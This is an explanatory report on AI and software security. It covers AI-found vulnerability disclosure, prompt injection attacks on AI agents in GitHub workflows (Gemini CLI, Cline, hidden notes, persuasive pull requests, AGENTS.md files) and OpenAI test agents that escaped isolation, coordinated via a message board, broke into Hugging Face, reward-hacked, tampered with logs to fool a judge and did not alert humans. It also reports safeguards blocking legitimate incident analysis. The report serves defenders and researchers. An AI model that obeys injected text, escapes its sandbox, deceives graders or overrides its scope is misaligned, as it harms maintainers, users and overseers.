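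The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up" under Project Zero's new policy, ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reported. The concern is strongest for volunteers. A company can move paid staff onto an urgent fix, but a volunteer with dozens of reports may miss the deadline, and publishing the flaw would then expose it to attackers before users can patch it. Anthropic's suggested patches should help, although about a third of the AI-written patches that passed the usual checks in the tests were inadequate. A maintainer in a hurry is more likely to accept an inadequate patch.

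Anthropic didn't keep to the old deadline. In June VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed 90 days without publication. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity findings were still overdue, and gave their maintainers another 30 days before it would publish. The delay may have protected users, but maintainers have less reason to meet a deadline if they expect Anthropic to let it pass.

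The deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, including reports from OSS Scanner. This free service, which Anthropic launched in October, scans a project at its maintainers' request and sends the maintainers the results to check. Reports go out faster, but the maintainers have to do the checking, the slowest part of the work, instead of Anthropic's firms.

### Akrites, a shared clearing house

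Several companies may scan the same open-source library and find the same flaw. On an Openwall mailing list (2026), David A. Wheeler quoted an example from Akrites, a new organisation, in which five reporters each describe the same vulnerability differently to a library's maintainers within a week. Each report takes time to read, and the reporters may propose conflicting fixes.

The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, launched Akrites in June 2026 to coordinate this work. SecurityBrief US listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the founding participants. A shared response team works with a project's maintainers on the fix and its disclosure, so they can deal with one group instead of five. Akrites was due to start operating in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*.

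Akrites also promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" when a critical package has no active maintainer. This fills a gap in the disclosure rules, since a deadline achieves little if nobody is there to write the fix. When a project has maintainers, they still control how fixes enter their code.

Another participant in the Openwall discussion worried that Akrites would duplicate the "distros" list, a private mailing list that operating-system distributors already use to coordinate fixes. If the two groups don't cooperate, maintainers could have one more channel to watch. Akrites will also collect reports of unfixed flaws from many companies in one place, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. Its founders have promised a confidential process, and they will need to carefully limit which participants can read each report.

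### The reported access to Mythos Preview

In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos Preview without permission. According to Fortune's (2026) account of the report, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location partly from information that hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor. Bloomberg said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* added that the access began on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing.

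Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. It did not confirm the access, so the details come from Bloomberg's reporting. No confirmed leak of the programme's unfixed findings had become public by early December 2026.

If the report is right, the group needed only a contractor's access and a guessable address, and didn't have to defeat any safeguard in the model. Anthropic could prevent this by checking each user's individual permission at the model itself, so that knowing the address isn't enough. The risk grows as more partners join the programme, because each brings its own employees and contractors.

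### Weaknesses in cryptography

A flaw in the mathematics of encryption affects every program that relies on it, whereas a flaw in a single program usually needs one patch. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

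The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Both are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

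A 30-day deadline would be too short here, because replacing a common encryption method can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems to post-quantum methods, but don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. They told everyone else to make the same move, but didn't describe the weaknesses. This lets defenders act without giving attackers the details, though outside experts can't check how serious the weaknesses are or work out which systems to replace first.

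The US National Security Agency, which breaks codes and protects government communications, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, The New York Times reported. The agency didn't immediately reply to a request for comment from AFP, according to AFP's story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but also to change systems quickly, since the findings may not stay secret until everyone has done so.

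### Did restricting the model help defenders?

The argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. Releasing a strong model to everyone would help attackers immediately, while defenders would still have to check the findings, fix the software and ship the fixes. In May Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The partners' software also runs on billions of people's devices, so their fixes protect many people who never use the model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) supported the decision on the day it was announced.

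The main objection is that most defenders had to wait. A hospital or small software company outside the programme could not search its own code with Mythos Preview, even though attackers might soon have a similar model. In June, as it expanded the programme to about 200 partners, Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The export controls added another inequality, since US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first.

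Anthropic replied that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the subtlest ones. Since August, its business customers have been able to scan their code with the stronger Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers don't get direct access to the model. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, which a person must approve, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. In November, Anthropic made the newer Mythos 5.2 available in the same way, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

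This is better than admitting more partners, because a malicious customer gets much less from it. The product still needs a reliable way to check that customers own the code they scan. Otherwise an attacker could submit someone else's program and receive a list of its flaws.

Restricting access gave defenders only a little extra time. Anthropic predicted in June that other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and in August it joined more than 100 companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). By October the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could already turn Firefox's public fixes into working attacks. Large partners with paid engineers could use those six months well, and Mozilla shipped hundreds of fixes. Open-source maintainers benefited much less, since most of the flaws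 Anthropic reported to them still had no known patch in November.

Anthropic's August package included $35 million in model credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Credits can pay for more scans and draft patches, but the main shortage is maintainers' time to review the results. Paying experienced people to check reports and finish patches would probably reduce the backlog more.

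## Agents in build systems misled by outside text

Maintainers short of time increasingly let AI agents sort bug reports and review proposed changes. Many of these agents run inside a project's build system, the automated service that compiles, tests and publishes its code. Build systems were vulnerable to outside text long before they ran AI agents, as a flaw in a UK government repository shows.

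### A comment that ran as code

The repository supported an important digital service and used GitHub Actions, GitHub's build system. Developers write workflows, which are lists of steps that GitHub runs on a machine called a runner whenever a chosen event happens. One such event is a new pull request, which is a proposed change to the code.

The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, which describes a trial of AI bug-finding, reports on a GitHub workflow that anyone could start by posting a specially structured comment on an open pull request. GitHub's usual protections against pull requests from unknown contributors didn't apply because the comment triggered the workflow, not the pull request itself. The workflow copied text from the comment into its deployment settings, and a later step executed whatever those settings contained.

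An outsider could therefore run code on the runner and might have stolen the workflow's secrets. These included its GitHub token, a credential that lets a program act on the repository. An attacker might have used the token to alter pull requests, approve workflow runs or turn an outsider into a trusted contributor. The government has fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone exploited it.

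### When a model reads the comment

Programmers can fix a flaw like this by making the workflow treat the comment as plain text and never execute it. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it receives its instructions and the text it should process in a single stream and can't reliably distinguish them. A comment in ordinary English can therefore be enough for prompt injection.

How much harm a misled agent can do depends on what it can reach. The dangerous combination is untrusted text, access to credentials or other private data, and a way to act or send data out. The developer Simon Willison called this the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three makes a misled agent much less useful to a thief.

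An agent that triages bug reports on GitHub easily ends up with untrusted input, access to secrets and a way to leak them. Anyone with an account can file a report, the runner usually holds a GitHub token, and the agent can often post comments. The agent can leak a secret without internet access, because anyone can read comments on a public project. Chrome's automated intake also reads strangers' reports.

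*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a scan of 13,392 workflows that use AI agents. The researchers traced how outsiders' text reached the agents and what the agents could then do, and confirmed 496 exploitable vulnerabilities.

### Google's triage agent

In December 2025 the security company Aikido demonstrated such an attack on a copy of the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, 2025) describes a workflow that pasted the title and body of each new issue (GitHub's name for a bug report or request) into a prompt for a Gemini model. The agent's command allowlist let it print text and view, edit or comment on an issue. The agent also had a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests.

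Aikido filed an issue about a broken login button and included text disguised as extra instructions from the project. The agent followed them and edited the issue to include the Gemini key and the GitHub token. Anyone could have read them on a public project. Aikido used a private copy and test credentials, so no real secret leaked, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report.

The workflow passed the issue's text to the prompt in a way that kept it from running as code. That would have stopped an attack like the one on the UK repository, but it didn't stop the model from following instructions in the text. The short allowlist didn't help either, because it let the agent edit issues, which publishes whatever the agent writes. With a tool that could only add labels from a fixed list, the agent would have had nowhere to write the keys.

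Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents for GitHub normally run only when the person who triggers them can change the repository. Each has a setting that lets anyone trigger it. Daelman called Anthropic's setting "extremely dangerous", because in Aikido's tests an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged token when it was on. Seventeen days after the article appeared, the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installations, added a workflow that used Anthropic's setting.

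### From an issue title to a published release

Cline's new workflow had Claude Opus 4.5 respond to each issue. The agent could run any command, edit files and use the web. The maintainers had restricted its GitHub token, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key for Claude. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a route from the agent to the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.

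The attack began with an issue title that told the agent to install a helper program before continuing. The agent did so in every test that Khan, a security researcher, ran on a copy of the repository. Installing the program also ran a script of the attacker's choice, which the model could not inspect beforehand.

That script could tamper with the project's cache, a store of files that workflows share to save time. It could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. Every night, a separate workflow loaded files from this cache and published a test version of Cline. The altered files would run inside that workflow and could steal its publishing credentials. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the nightly credentials could also publish production versions, so an attacker who stole them could bypass the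 approval.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published the details on 9 February. That day, Cline removed the agent's workflow, stopped its release workflows from using the cache and began replacing its credentials. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they held working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the old credentials.

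Cline had in fact deleted the wrong token for npm, the main store for JavaScript packages. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline said OpenClaw was not malicious. Whoever used the token could just as easily have published a program that stole developers' passwords.

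*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that the attacker found Khan's public test of the flaw before Khan published anything about it. Khan also noticed suspicious failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February. The attacker therefore probably stole the credentials while Cline was ignoring the reports, and removing the agent afterwards could not undo the theft.

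### Attacks in public repositories

A few other people are trying similar attacks. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents. GitHub lets users include notes that don't appear on the page but remain in the raw text, which most agents receive. An agent can therefore read text in a bug report that a maintainer viewing the page doesn't see.

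They found 43 attacks, about one for every 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to make the agent do some other job for the attacker, and eight to forge the agent's verdict. One attack in July 2026 targeted Gemini CLI again. It looked like an ordinary bug report, but in a hidden note the attacker addressed the agent that finds duplicate issues, named its real command-line tool, and asked the agent to copy the GitHub token in an encoded form that GitHub's automatic masking of secrets would miss. The attacker must have studied the project's public workflow files first.

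On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that reads old issues can still come across the attack. The true number of attempts is higher, because the search excluded visible text such as the issue title in the Cline attack.

Nakibly and Babo tested each of the 43 attacks once on each of five recent models, using simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed the instructions in eight attacks (19%), seven of which targeted triage agents. The other four models never did, but one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, gave no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, which blocks the attack but also leaves the bug report unsorted. A real attacker can try again by filing another issue, and projects are likely to choose small, cheap models for triage because the agent runs on every new issue.

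No model obeyed the hidden notes once the researchers removed them. But removing all such notes would cause trouble, because many projects use them to coordinate their own agents. Nakibly and Babo suggest removing only the notes that outsiders write. They also advise checking who wrote a note before acting on it, since anyone who can comment could imitate a project's hidden "approved" marker.

### Persuading a reviewer

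An attacker may be able to get an agent to approve bad code by describing the change convincingly, without giving the agent any orders. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) wrote pull requests that reintroduced 33 vulnerabilities open-source projects had already fixed. They tested these pull requests on private copies of the projects, using the projects' own AI reviewers, Claude Code and CodeRabbit.

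The reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 changes when these came with only a bare description. Crude claims, such as that an expert had written the code, did not help the attacker and sometimes made the reviewers more suspicious. The researchers then had another model write a detailed justification and revise it after each rejection. This got 32 of the 33 changes approved, at under $2 per attempt. One description contained a bogus mathematical proof that the vulnerability was impossible, and the reviewer gave that change 10 out of 10 for security.

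An attacker can copy any open-source project, test changes privately against its AI reviewer and submit only a version that passes. Approvals held in 76% of reruns with Claude Code and 66% with CodeRabbit, and the attacker needs only one approval. Hiding the description, commit message and code comments from the reviewer restored detection in all the affected cases. A project could review the code this way first and read the author's explanation afterwards.

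Stronger models are harder to persuade with a single attempt. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) gave eight review agents about 1,000 deceptive pull requests, with instructions that didn't mention security. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected most of them. Weaker models did worst when the description made a claim they couldn't check, such as an earlier approval, rejecting fewer than 35% of those pull requests. Of the changes that the open-weight model GLM-5 approved with this kind of description, it rejected over 80% when they came with other descriptions. The test includes only pull requests that had fooled at least one of two small models, so it makes those two look worse than a random sample would.

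Use-after-frees, the type of bug in the caption timer, were the hardest to recognise as a security problem. Opus 4.7 gave a security reason for rejecting them in only 30% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 20%. The agents often noticed the memory error without explaining how an attacker could use it, so a busy developer might treat it as a minor bug.

Evidence is mixed on whether misleading code comments affect models. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes one study in which such comments had no significant effect on leading models, though the study used only 100 samples. In another, fabricated safety claims did mislead models, and separating the code from its comments worked better as a defense than telling the model to distrust them.

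### Bug reports that ask for a backdoor

Agents that write patches are exposed in a similar way, since they work from bug reports. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote 150 real bug reports to add a harmful request disguised as routine maintenance. One such request was for a small helper function that would run any command an attacker supplied. They made five versions of each report, one for each type of attack.

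Three models produced patches that fixed the original bug, passed the tests and contained the new vulnerability in an average of 51.7% of cases. A typical attempt against a stronger model would probably succeed less often, because the models included the small GPT-5 Mini and the researchers used only reports that had already misled another agent. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025), an earlier test, found that 46 of 51 reports led to harmful results, including all ten aimed at build systems.

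Automatic checks did poorly. A model that screened the bug reports was right 62.3% of the time, a model that judged the finished patches 55.4%, and conventional code-scanning tools 39.4%. Combining report screening with patch checks raised accuracy to 65.9%, but about a third of the judgements were still wrong. A project that accepts bug reports from strangers can't rely on these checks to replace a developer's review.

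### Instructions that arrive with the code

Attackers can also put instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, which hold a project's rules for coding agents. Agents look for these files and treat them as orders from the project's owner. Before an agent reviews a pull request, the runner usually fetches the proposed version of the code. If the attacker has added such a file, the agent may load it as the project's own rules.

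In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether outside text could mislead AI agents in build systems by running real GitHub workflows on temporary repositories. Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the text of a pull request or issue, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted instructions in a configuration file. In one test, a pull request contained a security flaw and a file telling the reviewer that another team would check that kind of code. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent and ignored it when the file was present.

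The researchers then measured several defences against nine attacks, and checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary reviews.

| Defence | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't save the GitHub token on the runner's disk | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Delete Markdown files (such as AGENTS.md) before the review | 4 | 3 |
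| These three together | 4 | 2 |
| Ignore pull requests from outsiders | 4 | 0 |
| All four together | 3 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |

GitHub's standard step for fetching code saves the token on the runner's disk unless the project changes one line. Changing that line had no downside in these tests, so every project should do it. Ignoring outsiders stopped all nine attacks, but only because outsiders then got no automatic review.

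### Separating agents and limiting credentials

Removing the agent's permission to merge code stopped none of the nine attacks, because they were meant to steal a credential, distort the review or run up the owner's bill. It did prevent a misled agent from merging bad code on its own.

A stronger design splits the work. One agent reads the outsider's text but has no credentials or command line. It can answer only in a fixed form, such as a label from a list, because a free-written summary might carry the attacker's instructions. A second agent or a simple script has permission to make changes but never sees the original text. The first agent's answer can still be wrong. One of the 43 hidden attacks told a Microsoft project's triage agent to mark an issue as already checked, so a label like that should never be enough to allow a dangerous action. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test a full split.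 It should work well against theft but do less to improve the agent's judgement.

Keeping secrets out of any job that an outsider can start would have prevented the leak in Aikido's test and limited the harm from the UK flaw. Cline had largely done this, but its triage and release workflows shared a cache, so jobs that outsiders can start must also share nothing with jobs that hold secrets. The model's key is harder to remove. Gemini CLI hides its key from the commands the agent runs, but in the *GitInject* tests an injected command recovered it from the program that had launched the agent. It would be safer to keep the key on another machine that forwards the agent's requests to the model.

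Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from a theft that nobody notices. Cline's npm token still worked eight days after the company thought it had deleted it, whereas a token that expired after each release would have been useless by then. But code running inside the nightly workflow could have used even a short-lived credential immediately. Cline could also have limited what the credential could do by giving the nightly version its own package and a token that could publish nothing else, as Khan recommended.

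How much human approval helps depends on when it happens. GitHub can hold a workflow until a maintainer approves it, and refusing approval blocks all of these attacks. But once the maintainer approves, the agent reads the same text with the same permissions. A maintainer who looks only at the GitHub page won't see a hidden note, and having to read every issue first removes most of the benefit of automatic triage. Approval is more useful just before merging code or publishing a release. The person approving should then examine the code as well as the agent's verdict, and the agent should not have access to any credential that can publish without that approval.

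## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen similar behaviour in late May and had investigated it twice since, but the tests were running again when the break-in began.

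### A test of exploits with the safeguards off

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) draws its vulnerabilities from real software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 from the Linux kernel. An agent receives the program's code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then run code that the program should not allow, and prove this by retrieving a secret string called a flag. In the published design, a second agent judges whether the first used the intended flaw or a shortcut.

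In the first published results, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, with two hours per task. University researchers designed the benchmark with feedback from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI ran the July tests on its own machines, and ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved, according to a Hugging Face timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

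OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells to the public, and a research model that it never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that, for the test, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. This is reasonable, because if a filter stops the model from trying, the test can't show what an attacker who got past the filter could do. The published ExploitGym results also came from models with their safeguards off. But without the filters, the isolated environment is the only thing restraining the model.

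The agents escaped isolation through flaws in a shared package service that OpenAI let them use to install software. They also passed information between runs that should have been separate, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers.

OpenAI invited two research groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board in the package service, and about 700 took part in the attack. The research model ran about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%.

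OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models and datasets.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The problems began during training on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the files through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. By 26 May, agents were regularly exchanging notes this way and had found a route to the internet.

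Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. This was more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But when OpenAI dealt with the package service in early July, the leaders in charge of the response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff that something was probing the company's internal research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

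OpenAI has not explained that advice. Because the agents were being tested on attacks, their behaviour may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The alert also came on a Saturday, which may have made it harder to reach the team that had seen the same behaviour in May. But the responders already knew that the agents were acting on systems outside their task, and that was enough reason to pause the run while they found out more, even if they didn't understand the agents' aims.

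The agents had taken administrator control of the package service the day before the alert, and they kept it for more than a week. Late on 4 July their traffic overloaded the service and it stopped working. On 5 July responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, fixed the flaw they knew about and restricted what agents could ask it to do. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software, on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

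This was a sensible repair of the service, but OpenAI lists no measure from those two days that addressed the model or the tasks. The research model had been in training while the message board and the internet route were open, and on 8 July its agents found new ways to get both back.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the incident for 11 days. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and on 11 July agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of machines that work together). Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know what it was. The damage might have been worse if the coordinators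 had kept running. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Other agents went on attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained full control of a cluster there. Staff finally stopped the tests that day in response to an alert about unusual use of credentials. The next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed its role.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The company accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response, and is still reviewing how its staff handled them. A critique titled *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that OpenAI's technical report includes almost none of the models' reasoning and none from employees, though the company's shorter summary quotes the models at length.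 The missing account from employees matters more, because nobody outside the company can tell who decided to let the June run continue or what they knew. The independent investigators couldn't find out either, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response to the incident.

### Two companies investigating the same attack

Hugging Face uses language models to sort through security alerts, and this helped it detect the break-in from a combination of alerts. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but did not know whose system it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

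On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators connected their agents to the break-in at Hugging Face when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. In its own investigation, it had seen the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service.

Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attackers had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. This analysis took hours instead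 of the usual days, and it didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

When the independent investigators working inside OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, its cybersecurity filters also hindered them until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access. Hugging Face had no such access when it needed it, although OpenAI later added the company to a programme that places fewer restrictions on trusted defenders. Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting defenders.

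The blocks probably stop some attackers, and Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against them. A vetting programme like Anthropic's can avoid the problem, but only for companies that join before an attack. Hugging Face advises companies to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run on their own machines. A software maker with a bug-hunting pipeline should do the same, because its reports and proofs of concept contain much the same material as those logs.

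Outsiders soon asked for a fuller account. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), wanted OpenAI to share far more so that others could learn from the case. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August and that METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page analysis the same day.

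### Tasks that no model had ever solved

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

The clearest evidence comes from the impossible tasks, the 198 of 898 (22%) that none of OpenAI's models had ever answered correctly. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that at least one model had solved.

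Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. A flaw can crash a program without giving an attacker any way to control it. The agent that started the main message board concluded after seven hours that its flaw was of this kind and asked other agents for ideas. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, well over the 198 that went unsolved. One explanation is that OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so models may have "solved" some impossible tasks by another route.

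Task difficulty may not be the only cause, because agents also run for longer on hard tasks. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, and it had given some agents far larger budgets than its customers can use. Whatever the cause, an agent with an impossible task, a huge budget and no acceptable way to give up had few options besides cheating.

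Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to copy the original and received a high score. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that this sort of probing had become more common as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorised messaging between agents, such as sharing data, had also risen sharply, although unauthorised messages had not become more common overall.

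When Mozilla's agents cheated by changing a test setting, engineers noticed and updated the harness. In OpenAI's training runs, an automatic system gave out the rewards, so each time the model cheated successfully, the reward trained it to look for more loopholes.

### Cheating to get past a judge that wasn't there

In July OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. The independent investigators found a different motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge that checks how an agent got its flag, so they expected to fail if they simply submitted the flag.

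Much of the activity that followed was an attempt to fool this judge. Wijk and colleagues studied 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and 97 of them showed interest in learning about the scoring system or gaining access to it. This interest was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the agents, and the researchers didn't have time to check the classifications closely, so the numbers are approximate.

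OpenAI had never switched the judge on, so its version of the test would have accepted the flags, and the agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. An agent could also have submitted one of these flags and received full marks for an exploit it never built. A company that uses such scores to decide how dangerous a model is, or how good it is at finding bugs, needs to read a sample of the successful attempts.

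The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to deceive the judge. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the records they examined, and all the cases they noticed were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but OpenAI should clarify this, because any later audit depends on accurate records. A system outside the agent's machine should keep the record that people rely on.

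### Agents that recognised the problem and carried on

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

Messages from other agents could overcome an agent's refusal. One agent paused because its instructions covered the test target but not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. Attackers do something similar when they hide instructions in a bug report, but here the misleading text came from a copy of the same model or a similar one. The agents had no reliable way to tell who was entitled to give them orders.

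A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, but none of them alerted a human. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting the problem wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to report it, although they didn't look for one. A simple tool for reporting a broken task or a security problem would take little work to add to any harness. It wouldn't have stopped the agents that kept trying to cheat, but a single report on 8 July could have ended the run before it reached Hugging Face.

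These findings have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and covered only the period up to 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report discloses any important removals. The records were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so their account may be too kind to those agents.

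### The safeguards that were missing

OpenAI protects its customers' systems with several safeguards that were absent from these tests. Afterwards, it checked what each would have done.

| Safeguard | What it does | OpenAI's finding after the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity filters | Block dangerous hacking requests and answers | Would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe |
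| Production harness and system prompt | Give the model standing instructions to stay within its task | Can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by more than 100 times |
| Auto-review | Has a second model check risky actions before they happen | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs tested |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Has another model read an agent's reasoning and actions, and alert staff | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

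OpenAI only had to turn off the filters to measure the models' full ability. It could still have used other safeguards, such as the monitor, which doesn't stop an agent from attempting an exploit. OpenAI was already using such monitors on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these tests. It should have supervised the tests more closely than ordinary programming, because they measured hacking ability with the filters off.

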